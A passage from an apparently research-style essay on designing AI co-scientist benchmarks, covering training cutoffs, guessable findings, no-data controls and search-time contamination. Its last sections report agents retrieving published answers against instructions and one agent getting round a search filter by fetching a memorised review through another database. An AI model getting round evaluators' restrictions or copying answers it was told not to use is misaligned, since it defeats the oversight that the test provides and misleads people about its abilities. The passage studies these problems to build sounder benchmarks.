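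The three late drops matter more to a benchmark builder, because they suggest that a model's training data included material from after its reported cutoff. The drop came one month after the reported cutoff for Grok 3, two months after for Grok 4, and seven months after for GPT-3.5 Turbo (April 2022 instead of September 2021). The builder should therefore use the later of the reported cutoff and the last measured drop.

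Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although OpenAI reports July 2024 and the model's quiz scores dropped in September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, nine months before the date Anthropic reports.

These measurements all concern news. *LLMLagBench* doesn't show when a model's knowledge of biomedical papers ends, and that date may differ because developers may collect journal articles separately from web pages. A builder could measure it with the same method, using questions about dated abstracts instead of news reports. The questions would have to be hard to guess, since even news questions produce some false signals. Pęzik and colleagues found that a version of Mistral Small 3.2, trained further by other developers, earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. They attribute such scores to lucky guesses and grading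 errors. Findings that follow from general biology would be much easier to guess than news.

### What the first models tested could have read

Panigrahi and colleagues tested seven models in their main comparison on sc-HeurekaBench. The table gives the dates that Pęzik and colleagues list for three of them. For a fourth, MedGemma-27B, it gives the dates listed for Gemma 3 27B, the model Google built it on. The other three are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, which *LLMLagBench* does not cover.

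| Model | Reported cutoff | Measured drops | Open-ended questions from before the reported cutoff, by journal date | Same, counting the atlas preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 0 of 50 | At least 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | At least 11 | At least 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | At least 11 | At least 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | At least 37 | At least 37 |

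The counts are minimums because Panigrahi and colleagues list only a journal and a year for each source paper. Of the open-ended questions, 37 come from 2024 papers, all published before Claude Sonnet 4's reported cutoff. The other 13 come from 2025 papers, and any of these with a 2024 preprint would raise the total. The muscle atlas certainly came out before the cutoffs of GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, and some of the other 2024 papers probably did too.

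The GPT-4o row is the clearest case of a journal date giving false reassurance. The model's reported and measured cutoffs agree, and no source paper had appeared in a journal by then, so the benchmark looks entirely safe for this model. However, the preprint behind 11 open-ended and 10 multiple-choice questions was public before the cutoff. It also predates every drop in the table, so the choice between reported and measured cutoffs makes no difference to those 21 questions.

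Early publication does not prove that any model recalled the atlas. The no-data control had removed the questions that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could both answer. GPT-4o also averaged only 1.68 out of 5 on the open-ended questions, so anything it remembered helped little. Panigrahi and colleagues break the scores down by question type, but separate scores for the atlas questions would make the results easier to interpret.

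### Newer knowledge after the cutoff

A model's reported cutoff may cover only the text used in pretraining. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on worked examples, human ratings and graded tasks, some of which may be newer. For example, a specialist might base a training exercise on a paper published last month. Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing reported cutoffs with publication dates cannot rule out this kind of exposure.

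Developers also update models without changing their names. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the seven-month discrepancy came out in January 2024, months after the model's first release, so an update may have added the later knowledge. A benchmark report should therefore give the exact version of each model and the dates of the runs. The file of a downloadable model cannot contain anything from after its release, so, as Pęzik and colleagues point out, the release date is a firm upper limit on how recent the model's knowledge can be. The release date is a less reliable limit for a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

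In chat products, the system prompt is another source of newer information. The model receives these standing instructions before the user's first message, and the developer can include recent facts in them. A few lines about an election will not help a model analyse gene activity, but they could distort a cutoff test based on news questions. The tester should therefore run the model without the product's system prompt where possible.

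For BioStudyBench, Li and colleagues decided against telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Earlier work had found that models still use later knowledge when it is relevant to the answer, and that such instructions do not stop them recalling memorised values.

### Choosing a safe date

Li and colleagues took the latest reported cutoff among their eight models, June 2026, and accepted only papers that first appeared from July onwards. They dated each paper by the earliest of its preprint, online and print dates. This removed 95 candidates that had earlier preprints and would have passed a check based on the journal date alone.

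| Model | Reported cutoff | Time from cutoff to 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | None, if data run to the end of June |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 May 2026 | About six weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | Two months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | Three months |
| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 | Five months |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 | Six months |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | November 2025 | Seven months |
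| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | Nine months |

The developers reported all the cutoffs in the table, and an error would matter more for some models than for others. Qwen3.8 27B's cutoff would have to be nine months later than reported before any source paper could have been in its training data, whereas an error of a few days could matter for Claude Opus 5.5. The dates also differ in precision, since OpenAI gives a day and Anthropic only a month.

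A margin between the cutoff and the first eligible paper would reduce this risk. The discrepancies in *LLMLagBench* suggest that one or two months would usually be enough and that seven would have covered the worst case, though 23 older models are a small sample to base a rule on. A long margin delays the benchmark. With a cutoff at the end of June 2026, a seven-month margin would exclude any paper from before February 2027, and by then the developers would probably have released new models with later cutoffs.

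A builder can avoid some of the delay by setting the margin separately for each model. For MiMo V2.6 Pro and Qwen3.8 27B, the margin is already at least seven months on every BioStudyBench task. For Claude Opus 5.5, the builder could report scores on the July and September papers separately. But with only 25 tasks, each monthly group would be small, and a difference between them could easily be due to chance.

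Automatic dating also needs a check by hand, because software can fail to match a preprint to its journal article. The muscle atlas preprint has "ageing" in its title where the article has "aging", and the author list grew from 27 to 32, so an exact match on either title or authors would miss the connection. A person can search for the first and last authors together with the topic, then look through conference programmes, data archives and the code repository's history. They should also check that the earlier version contains the finding in the question, since a revision may have added it.

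A small benchmark is worth checking in full. sc-HeurekaBench has 13 source papers, and one person could search for earlier versions of all of them in a day or two. For a pool of hundreds, a random sample gives an estimate of how many preprints the software missed. If a search finds no earlier version for any of 30 sampled papers, the true share with one could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take a sample of about 300 papers, again with no earlier versions found.

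## Guessing a new finding without looking at the data

Even if a benchmark builder gets both dates right and no model has read the source paper, a model may still make an informed guess at the finding from what it learned about the field before its cutoff, as with IL6 in ageing muscle.

### Why new findings are often predictable

Researchers usually test whether one thing affects another because earlier studies or known biology suggest that it does, so a well-read outsider would often have expected the result. When Li and colleagues built BioStudyBench, a benchmark of recent biomedical papers, they listed some pairs whose relationship any model should have learned, such as body fat and diabetes, frailty and death, and a drug and a side effect listed on its label. A paper that confirms one of these in another country's survey is new, but the direction of its result is easy to predict.

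New data can also come from an old process. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five language models on six datasets released after their cutoffs. Three came from new experiments, and three consisted of June 2026 records from bike-share and bus services that had published data for years. With 100 examples to learn from, the models explained 76 to 90 per cent of the variation in the values they had to predict. The three best conventional machine-learning methods explained 83 to 85 per cent. The paper attributes the models' performance to the variable names, which suggest what relationships to expect. A co-scientist can use the same information when it opens a table with labelled columns.

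### Betting on 2,131 new papers

Li and colleagues measured how predictable new findings are by giving GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a neutral research question from each of 2,131 papers that had appeared after its cutoff. The model had no data or tools. The prompt told it to bet on the result as if a colleague had asked for a prediction before running the analysis. It had to predict the direction of the effect and whether it would be statistically significant, make a numerical guess, and report whether it recognised the finding. Li and colleagues compared its answers with the main claim in each paper's abstract.

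GPT-6 Sol's guess matched both the direction and the significance of the effect in 83 per cent of the papers that reported one. Among papers that gave a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values that the paper's data reasonably support), its numerical guess fell inside the interval in 52 per cent.

For 85 per cent of the papers, GPT-6 Sol's output indicated no prior knowledge of the finding, yet its guesses matched 81 per cent of the reported effects in those papers. Its overall success rate was 85 per cent for papers from July, 82 per cent for August and 83 per cent for September. If some findings had leaked into its training data before publication, the July rate would probably have exceeded the others by more. Self-reports are weak evidence of what a model remembers, but the two results together make recall an unlikely explanation for most of the successes.

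Predictability depended heavily on where the data came from:

| Source of the paper's data | Reported effects matched in direction and significance | Numerical guesses inside the paper's interval |
|---|---|---|
| NHANES, a US health and nutrition survey | 87% of 418 | 59% of 374 |
| CHARLS, a survey of older people in China | 93% of 192 | 55% of 159 |
| MIMIC, US hospital records | 90% of 167 | 48% of 155 |
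| SEER, US cancer registries | 83% of 75 | 60% of 67 |
| FAERS, US reports of drug side effects | 97% of 29 | 30% of 27 |
| Genetic association studies | 62% of 58 | 36% of 56 |
| All other sources | 79% of 734 | 48% of 475 |

NHANES, CHARLS, MIMIC and FAERS are free or easy to obtain, and researchers have already searched them for almost every plausible link, so new findings from them are easier to guess. This is a problem for benchmark builders, because open data is one of their main requirements. Findings from the genetic studies are harder to predict because each study chooses its own genetic variants and outcome data.

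The FAERS row shows how much the form of the question matters. GPT-6 Sol nearly always correctly predicted that a drug and a side effect would go together in the reports, but it seldom correctly predicted how strongly.

### The help that publication bias gives

GPT-6 Sol matched the finding in only 16 per cent of 101 papers that reported no significant effect. It predicted a significant effect for 61 per cent of these null findings.

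This hardly lowered its overall score, because so few of the papers reported null results. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, which is known as publication bias. About 94 per cent of the findings that Li and colleagues could score were effects, so a model that always predicts an effect gets the significance right most of the time, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

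GPT-6 Sol matched 83 per cent of the findings that reported an effect and 16 per cent of the null findings, or about 79 per cent overall. If half the papers had reported null findings and both success rates had stayed the same, it would have matched about 50 per cent.

Publication bias shapes both the literature that a model learns from and the papers that a benchmark builder can choose. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful, minus the share that are true or hold up on replication. If those shares were 92 and 36 per cent, the gap would be 56 points, and a model trained on that literature would greatly overestimate how often hypotheses succeed.

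*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a test of whether models inherit this optimism. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show models only the information available when each trial began, and check whether the models were too optimistic about the trials that failed. The paper reports no results, but GPT-6 Sol's record on null findings matches its prediction.

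An assistant that expects every hypothesis to succeed gains points on a benchmark made of published findings, but it would do harm in a laboratory because it is a poor judge of which hypotheses to drop.

### Predicting experiments in other fields

In early work, Lehr (2024) reported that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) soon provided a counterexample. The researchers took 200 abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". Human experts chose the version they believed. For each language model, the researchers counted the version whose text was less surprising to the model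 as its choice.

On average, the 15 models scored 81.4 per cent and the 171 experts scored 63.4 per cent; random choice would give 50. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were using the background and methods too. Models with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, did about as well as larger ones.

Luo and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models were recalling text from their training data. A standard test showed no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and scores were no higher for articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have had a preprint in the training data. A small model that the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items and all preprints, also beat the experts. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general patterns linking methods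 to results.

Publication bias cannot explain that result, because both versions of an abstract usually report an effect. But choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than stating a result without seeing any options. The altered version may also read slightly less naturally for reasons unrelated to neuroscience.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, set models the harder task of forecasting the size of each effect. Economists often register a trial publicly before running it, describing the treatment and the outcomes they will measure, which leaves less room for selective reporting. Vivalt gave models these descriptions but no web search, then compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' cutoffs.

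The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is small compared with the normal spread of outcomes between people. But most of these treatments have small effects, so always predicting zero also does quite well. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error, which penalises large misses, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect of the other papers. The models did not report recalling a result for any paper in the sample, though they did report recalling some for papers that Vivalt had excluded because findings were already public.

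On the same 21 papers, the older GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.030, compared with 0.021 for the stronger GPT-6 Astra. The findings came after both models' cutoffs. Choosing newer papers for each generation of models will therefore not keep the accuracy of informed guesses constant.

Models' forecasts look weaker in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and what was measured, then asks for the result. Models answered 14 to 26 per cent correctly, and human experts about 20 per cent. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by only about three percentage points.

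The answer format probably accounts for much of the difference from neuroscience. Some SciPredict questions are multiple choice, but others require a number within a set range or a written answer that meets up to ten criteria. The models generally did worst on the numerical questions. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better, as they did in economics.

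The two studies also differ on whether a model's confidence indicates its accuracy. In the neuroscience study, the models were right more often when they were more confident. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, the models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent however predictable they rated the outcome, while the human experts' accuracy rose from about 5 to about 80 per cent as they rated outcomes more predictable. It is therefore safer for a benchmark builder to have a model guess and check its answers than to ask it which questions it could guess.

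### From 404,019 records to 25 tasks

Li and colleagues chose the tasks for BioStudyBench from all 404,019 PubMed records that first became public between July and September 2026. They removed reviews, editorials and case reports, then used GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify the rest in two passes. A study had to analyse existing data instead of collecting its own, make a single claim that a program could score, and use data that an outsider could obtain. GPT-6 Sol guessed the findings of the 2,131 studies that met these criteria.

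The bets served as a recall screen, which moved a paper down the list if GPT-6 Sol had predicted its finding. A language-model reviewer then graded each paper on four questions:

- Can an outsider download the data?
- Would two competent analysts with the same file reach the same conclusion?
- Is the result clear enough not to flip with a small change in the analysis?
- How likely is a model to guess it?

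If the bet had matched both direction and significance, the paper could not get the top grade.

Only 35 studies passed this stage. Li and colleagues dropped two on scientific grounds and eight because the data were inaccessible, leaving 25, or about 1 in 16,000 of the original records.

Reviewers had earlier checked 320 candidates by hand, and their verdicts show which kinds of study tend to fail. Eight of the 55 standard survey analyses were suitable, and most of the others tested a link that could be predicted from textbook knowledge. None of the 29 studies based on surveys of older people were suitable, mainly because the researchers had built their own indices or had not stated which rounds of the survey they used. Studies of trends in registered deaths did best, with three of four suitable.

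At least 13 of the 25 surviving tasks require a number that nobody would have had reason to memorise, such as the share of Brazilian workers who work at night. In others, the agent must say whether a link exists, such as one between magnesium in the blood and depression, for which the study found no significant association.

### The same tasks with and without data

Li and colleagues ran eight models on every task under two conditions, three times each. With data and tools, an agent had up to 90 minutes and 300 turns to find and download the public data itself, search older literature and run its analysis. In the no-data control, the model had to predict every value the question asked for. An answer passed if its main estimate fell within the source paper's confidence interval or, for findings reported only as an association, if its direction and significance matched the paper's.

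| Model | Passed without data | Passed with data and tools | Raw gain (points) | Share of remaining room closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44.0 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 54.7 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 46.6 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 50.7 | 67% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 54.6 | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 50.7 | 68% |
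| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40.0 | 55% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 | 42% |

The no-data scores are high for tasks that had already been screened against guessing. GPT-6 Astra passed half of them without data. The screen used one model's guess for each paper, and another model, or the same model on another attempt, may guess differently. A benchmark that reported only the scores with data would have credited agents with analysis on many tasks they could have passed without the data.

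The large gains suggest that the agents did use the data. On two tasks that Li and colleagues describe, the models' guesses differed widely, but their estimates converged on the published value after they analysed the data. But the gain also includes any benefit from the literature search, which the agent has only in the run with data. An earlier study of a similar population, for example, could improve its guess. Separating the two effects would require a third condition, in which the agent has the literature but not the data.

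### Two ways to measure the gain

The simplest measure of how much the data helped is the raw gain, w − n, where n is the pass rate without data and w is the pass rate with data. The gain is 94.7 − 50.7 = 44.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 74.7 − 24.0 = 50.7 points for GPT-6 Luna, so by this measure Luna benefited more.

But Astra had much less room to improve. The other measure divides the gain by the room that was left:

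share of remaining room closed = (w − n) / (100 − n)

This ratio is 89 per cent for Astra (44.0 / 49.3) and 67 per cent for Luna (50.7 / 76.0), so Astra is now well ahead.

The two measures make different assumptions about how guessing and analysis combine. Suppose an agent passes the n per cent of tasks it could have guessed and solves a share a of the rest by analysis. Its raw gain is (100 − n) × a points, which shrinks as n rises even if the agent analyses equally well. The share of remaining room closed stays at a. If a is 80 per cent, an agent that can guess 20 per cent of the tasks gains 64 points, and one that can guess 50 per cent gains only 40.

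Suppose instead that an agent ignores its prior knowledge once it has the data, and analyses 80 per cent of all tasks correctly. If it could have guessed 20 per cent of the answers without the data, it closes 75 per cent of the gap between its guessing rate and a perfect score. If it could have guessed 50 per cent, it closes only 60 per cent of the gap, although its analysis is no worse. For such an agent, the plain pass rate with data is the fairest measure.

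Real agents fall between these two cases. Li and colleagues found that data seldom overturned a claim a model had already guessed correctly, which fits the first case better. The share of the remaining room that an agent closes is therefore probably the better single number for BioStudyBench, although it becomes unstable when n is close to 100. Both pass rates should appear beside it. With 25 tasks, one task is worth four points in a single run, so the difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash's 91 per cent and Astra's 89 is too small to be meaningful.

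Neither measure shows whether a model derived a particular answer from the data. A high gain means only that the data helped the model on average.

### HeurekaBench's controls

Panigrahi and colleagues ran two comparisons on sc-HeurekaBench without showing models the data. In one, GPT-5 got 34.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 53.4 per cent on BAISBench. They conclude that their method produces questions that are harder to answer from knowledge alone.

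The BAISBench figure is a serious problem for that benchmark, because a model can pass half of a data analysis test without any data. Models can evidently guess the answers to other questions besides the one about matrix fibroblasts in newborn lungs.

The result is less clear as a comparison of methods, though, because sc-HeurekaBench had been through a no-data filter and BAISBench had not. If GPT-5 could have answered all 32 of the multiple-choice questions that filtering removed, it would have scored about 60 per cent on the original 82. This assumption is extreme, because reviewers removed some of the 32 for other reasons, such as duplication. But it shows that the filter alone could explain the whole gap, even if the checks against code and data had no effect.

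In the other comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 answered the questions first alone and then inside the Biomni agent, which had the data. Its average score on open-ended questions rose from 1.90 to 2.56 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its score on multiple-choice questions rose from 22 to 44 per cent. These gains were 21 and 28 per cent of the largest possible gains, far smaller shares than the agents achieved on BioStudyBench. The models date from different years and the tasks are very different, so this contrast cannot show which benchmark is harder.

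Claude Sonnet 4's score of 1.90 without the data is low because the judge requires evidence from the dataset. An answer whose facts are all correct but unsupported scores 2, so a model without data that knew something relevant to nearly every question would still average close to 2. Some of the rise to 2.56 may have come from adding numbers to facts that the model could already have stated.

### Filtering with a model that is also under test

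Panigrahi and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to filter HeurekaBench's questions, then included both models in their comparison. This biases the comparison, because the filter removes questions that these two models can guess but keeps questions that only other models can guess.

Discarding the questions that one model can guess can make that model look worse than an equally good one. Suppose models A and B can each guess 40 of 100 questions, and 30 of those are the same. Given the data, each also solves half of the questions it cannot guess, so both score 70 per cent. If a builder discards the 40 questions that A can guess, 60 are left. A can guess none of these and solves half by analysis, so it scores 50 per cent. B can still guess 10 and solves half of the other 50, so it scores 58 per cent.

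The raw gain from the data is biased in the opposite direction. On the filtered set, the data raise A's score by 50 points and B's by about 42, compared with 30 for each before filtering. A builder who filters with A and then reports A's gain from the data will overstate it.

HeurekaBench's filter is milder than this because it discarded a question only if both models could guess the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 still got the best score on open-ended questions despite the bias. On multiple-choice questions, however, it scored 44 per cent, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no part in the filtering, scored 46 per cent. The filter could easily have caused a gap that small.

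The bias also depends on how much the models' guesses overlap. Luo and colleagues found that language models tend to find the same items difficult. The average correlation in item difficulty was 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between models and human experts. Removing the questions one model can guess therefore also removes many that other models could guess, which makes filtering useful and limits the unfairness to the model used for filtering.

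Screening questions with a model that is not being tested avoids the most direct form of the problem. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Sol, which was not one of the eight models they tested. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna come from the same developer and generation as Sol, so the screen may have removed more of the questions they could guess than of those Claude or Gemini could guess. The table shows no obvious sign of this, as Astra had the highest no-data score. Every tested model still needs its own no-data control on the final questions, whichever model does the screening.

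### Keeping only the findings that models cannot guess

A stricter builder could discard every question that any model can guess. The scores would then be easier to interpret, but the benchmark would fill up with surprising findings, which are less likely to be true.

A reported effect is more likely to be real if the hypothesis was plausible before the study. Suppose that a study detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time, and wrongly reports one 5 per cent of the time when there is none. If 50 of 100 plausible hypotheses are true, studies of all 100 would report 40 real effects and 2.5 false ones, so 94 per cent of the reported effects would be real. If 10 of 100 unlikely hypotheses are true, studies of all 100 would report 8 real effects and 4.5 false ones, so only 64 per cent would be real.

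A model's failure to guess a finding is stronger evidence against the finding when the model's predictions are usually accurate. Vivalt's forecasts tracked the real effects closely, so a large miss in that field is some reason to doubt the result. In the sciences covered by SciPredict, models miss most findings, so a miss is little evidence about whether the finding is true.

A finding that is false only because of chance can still make a fair question, since the dataset does contain the association. A mistake in the paper's method does more harm, because a careful agent that avoids the mistake will be marked wrong.

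Li and colleagues' grading rules partly address this by generally requiring a reported effect to have a p-value of 0.005 or less, or a similarly wide margin, to get the top grade for robustness. In the long-shot example, a threshold of 0.005 would reduce the false effects from 4.5 to 0.45, and 95 per cent of the reported effects would be real, if the studies were large enough to still detect 80 per cent of the true ones. A strict threshold does not catch errors of method, which can produce a tiny p-value in a large dataset.

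Agreement between agents could help to find tasks where the published answer is questionable. On one BioStudyBench task, the models' estimates moved closer together once they had the data but stayed above the published value. The agents may all have made the same mistake, or the published value may come from an analysis that the paper did not fully describe. A person would have to check which, but only on the few tasks where strong agents agree with one another and not with the paper.

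Discarding every predictable finding would also make the benchmark less like research, because many research results confirm what people expected, and laboratories still need to know how large the effect is. A builder can often keep such a finding and ask a harder question about it. In the side-effect reports, asking for the strength of the link instead of its direction cut GPT-6 Sol's success from 97 to 30 per cent. This works only if the published interval is narrow, because a wide one is easy to hit by guessing.

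Well-supported null findings are another good source of questions. Models are bad at guessing them, and when a study of many thousands of people finds no effect, a small sample can't be the reason. Li and colleagues accept a null only if the study is large and its confidence interval stays close to no effect. Only 104 of the 2,131 papers reported one. A builder would also have to mix nulls with real effects, because an agent that always answered "no effect" would pass a test made only of nulls.

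## Finding the published answer during the test

Null results and precise numbers are hard to guess, but an agent with web access can look them up in the source paper. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds the source paper or the benchmark's own material online during the test.

### Hard to remember, easy to look up

Builders of search benchmarks use recent facts to force agents to search. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 per cent of BrowseComp's questions without search tools, because facts in a fixed test gradually enter the training data of later models. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses recent events instead. A question from a recent paper also pushes a co-scientist to search. It can't answer from memory, but the paper is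 usually free to read, so searching becomes the easiest way to get the answer.

A single web search can be enough to find a test answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a web search for each of 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The top five results included the correct answer for 25.3 per cent of the questions, though some of those results were probably ordinary reference pages. For 13.8 per cent, the results contained both the answer and much of the question's wording, which suggests they included a copy of the test.

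Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts. For about 3.4 per cent of the questions, the agents came across copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. One agent calculated an answer, then found a different one in a copy and submitted that instead. To check whether these questions were simply easier, the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 per cent.

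Cutting off the web would prevent all this, but Li and colleagues decided against it for BioStudyBench. Agents need the literature to look up variable definitions, codebooks and the conventions of earlier studies. For example, a survey file may record a refusal to answer as the number 7, and an agent without the codebook could treat it as a quantity. BioStudyBench agents also have to download the data themselves. The builder therefore has to block the paper that contains the answer without blocking the rest of the literature.

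### Three levels of contamination

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divided the problem into three levels of increasing severity. They tested agents on six sets of medical questions, mainly using Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could read in full.

| Level | What the agent finds | How Wang and colleagues detected it |
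|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Search results that point to a benchmark, a dataset site or an exam-preparation site | Matched web addresses against a list of patterns |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but no answer | Measured the longest stretch of text shared by page and question, relative to the question's length |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | Had an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the page |

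When checked against human labels, the judge caught 83.3 per cent of the explicit answers in one set and raised no false alarms. In another set, about 95 per cent of the cases it flagged were genuine.

Only finding explicit answers consistently helped. Questions that triggered a metadata match had higher accuracy than the rest on four sets and lower accuracy on two. Finding question context alone often went with worse results, probably because agents search longest on the questions they find hardest. On MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found explicit answers to 507 of 2,089 questions and got about 95 per cent of them right, compared with 87 per cent overall. The share of correct tentative answers rose from 19 to 79 per cent in the turn after it found an answer, but this rise is exaggerated because Wang and colleagues counted a turn with no answer as wrong.

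The reported score inflation of up to 4 points comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8 per cent overall and 20.8 per cent on the questions without a metadata match. But it found an explicit answer to only three of the 149. Without those three, its score would be 23.3 per cent, a drop of 1.5 points. The remaining difference may only mean that the questions with and without a match were not equally hard.

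A benchmark can leak many answers even when scores rise only slightly. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, yet it scored 99 per cent with search and 97 without. The formula for recall, r + (1 − r)s, explains this if r is the share of answers the agent looks up and s is its score without search. With r at 0.6 and s at 0.97, it gives 98.8 per cent. With the same access, an agent that could solve only 40 per cent of the questions by itself would rise to 76 per cent. Co-scientist benchmarks are often that hard, so lookups would distort their scores much more.

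Restricting an agent to scholarly sources does not reliably stop it from finding published answers either. Valyu, an agent with a curated search system that covers PubMed, leaked no answers on the 100 MedQA exam questions, but it often leaked them on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Wang and colleagues give the PubMedQA leakage rate as 78 per cent in one place and 65 per cent in another.

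Their judge would also miss much of this kind of leakage in a co-scientist benchmark. Its instructions are to flag a page only if it contains the exact question beside the answer, and to treat other literature as legitimate knowledge. A source paper contains the finding but not the builder's question, so the judge would let it pass. Builders need to look for the paper itself, by title and identifier. They also need to allow for a model identifying the benchmark, since at least one model has done this with a public benchmark during a test.

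### Blocking one review

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of hiding the published answer from an agent while leaving the rest of the web open. Their benchmark, SciConBench, uses systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that gathers and weighs the studies on medical questions. A language model turns each review's objective into a question, and the review's conclusion is the reference answer. The agent has to find the relevant studies and write its own conclusion, but does not analyse data.

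The benchmark had 9,214 questions by October 2026. The main test used 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest reported cutoff among the tested models. Agents could search Google, search scientific papers and open web pages. A filter removed search results that came from Cochrane's review database, had "Cochrane" or the review's title in their title, or appeared after the review. It also blocked any page whose text contained "Cochrane" or the review's title.

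The table gives F1 scores, which combine accuracy and completeness as in FIRE-Bench but run from 0 to 1.

| System | No tools | Open web | Web with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

All eight systems scored lower with the filter, by 0.020 to 0.172. The filter acted on 49.6 to 81.8 per cent of Google searches, depending on the agent. On the open web, agents retrieved the published conclusion despite instructions not to use Cochrane reviews. ReplicationBench's agents had also copied printed results against instructions. But finding the answer did not guarantee a good score. With open access, o3-deep-research scored only 0.508, while submitting the reviews' own conclusions earns 0.95.

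Jung and colleagues attribute much of the open-web performance to retrieval of the published answer. But lost evidence could explain part of the drop when the tools are filtered. The filter also blocks many medical papers that mention Cochrane only because their authors searched its databases or used its method for judging bias. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse with filtered tools than with no tools, which leakage cannot explain.

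A manual check suggests that the filter seldom blocked harmless material, so leakage probably accounts for most of the drop. Jung and colleagues examined 150 tool outputs, half of which the filter had blocked. Their rates imply that 70 of the 75 blocked outputs were leaks, as were two of the 75 it let through. The filter caught every copy of the target reviews in the sample, and the leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage of a review.

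GPT-5.1 received about ten unblocked outputs per question. If each had a two-in-75 chance of leaking the answer, the agent would see at least one leak on about a quarter of the questions. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and leaks probably cluster on reviews that attracted press coverage.

Agents also find ways around a filter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had memorised a review's identifier and used the page-opening tool to request the article from the Europe PMC database. Jung and colleagues blocked that route and expect to keep changing the rules as agents find others. Earlier versions of a review are harder to exclude because their titles may differ, and their conclusions may overlap with those of the new one. Jung and colleagues accept some of this overlap, since people who update a review also start from the previous version.

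The filter does not stop a model from recalling a review it saw in training. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested newer models on 185 reviews published from July 2025 onwards, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 0.411. Another of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, has a reported cutoff of June 2026, so many of those reviews could have been in its training data.

### Date limits and an audit

BioStudyBench combines recent source papers with restricted search. Li and colleagues disabled general web search and gave agents tools for eight sources, including PubMed, the gene-expression archive GEO and the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The restrictions work in this order:

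1. Each query to a database carries a date limit, so the database should return only records from before the cutoff.
2. The tool checks the date of every record that comes back, because database dates are unreliable.
3. The tool removes forward links, such as the list of later papers that cite a record. Without this step, an agent could open an old study and find the source paper among its citations, perhaps with the result in its title.
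4. A blocklist for each task covers the source paper's DOI (its permanent identifier), its PubMed numbers and its publisher's web addresses.
5. The agent's own code can connect only to permitted hosts, such as the government servers that distribute the data and the sites that supply software packages.
6. After the run, an audit looks up every identifier the agent met or cited in Europe PMC and Crossref, a registry of publications, and flags any paper that first appeared after the cutoff.

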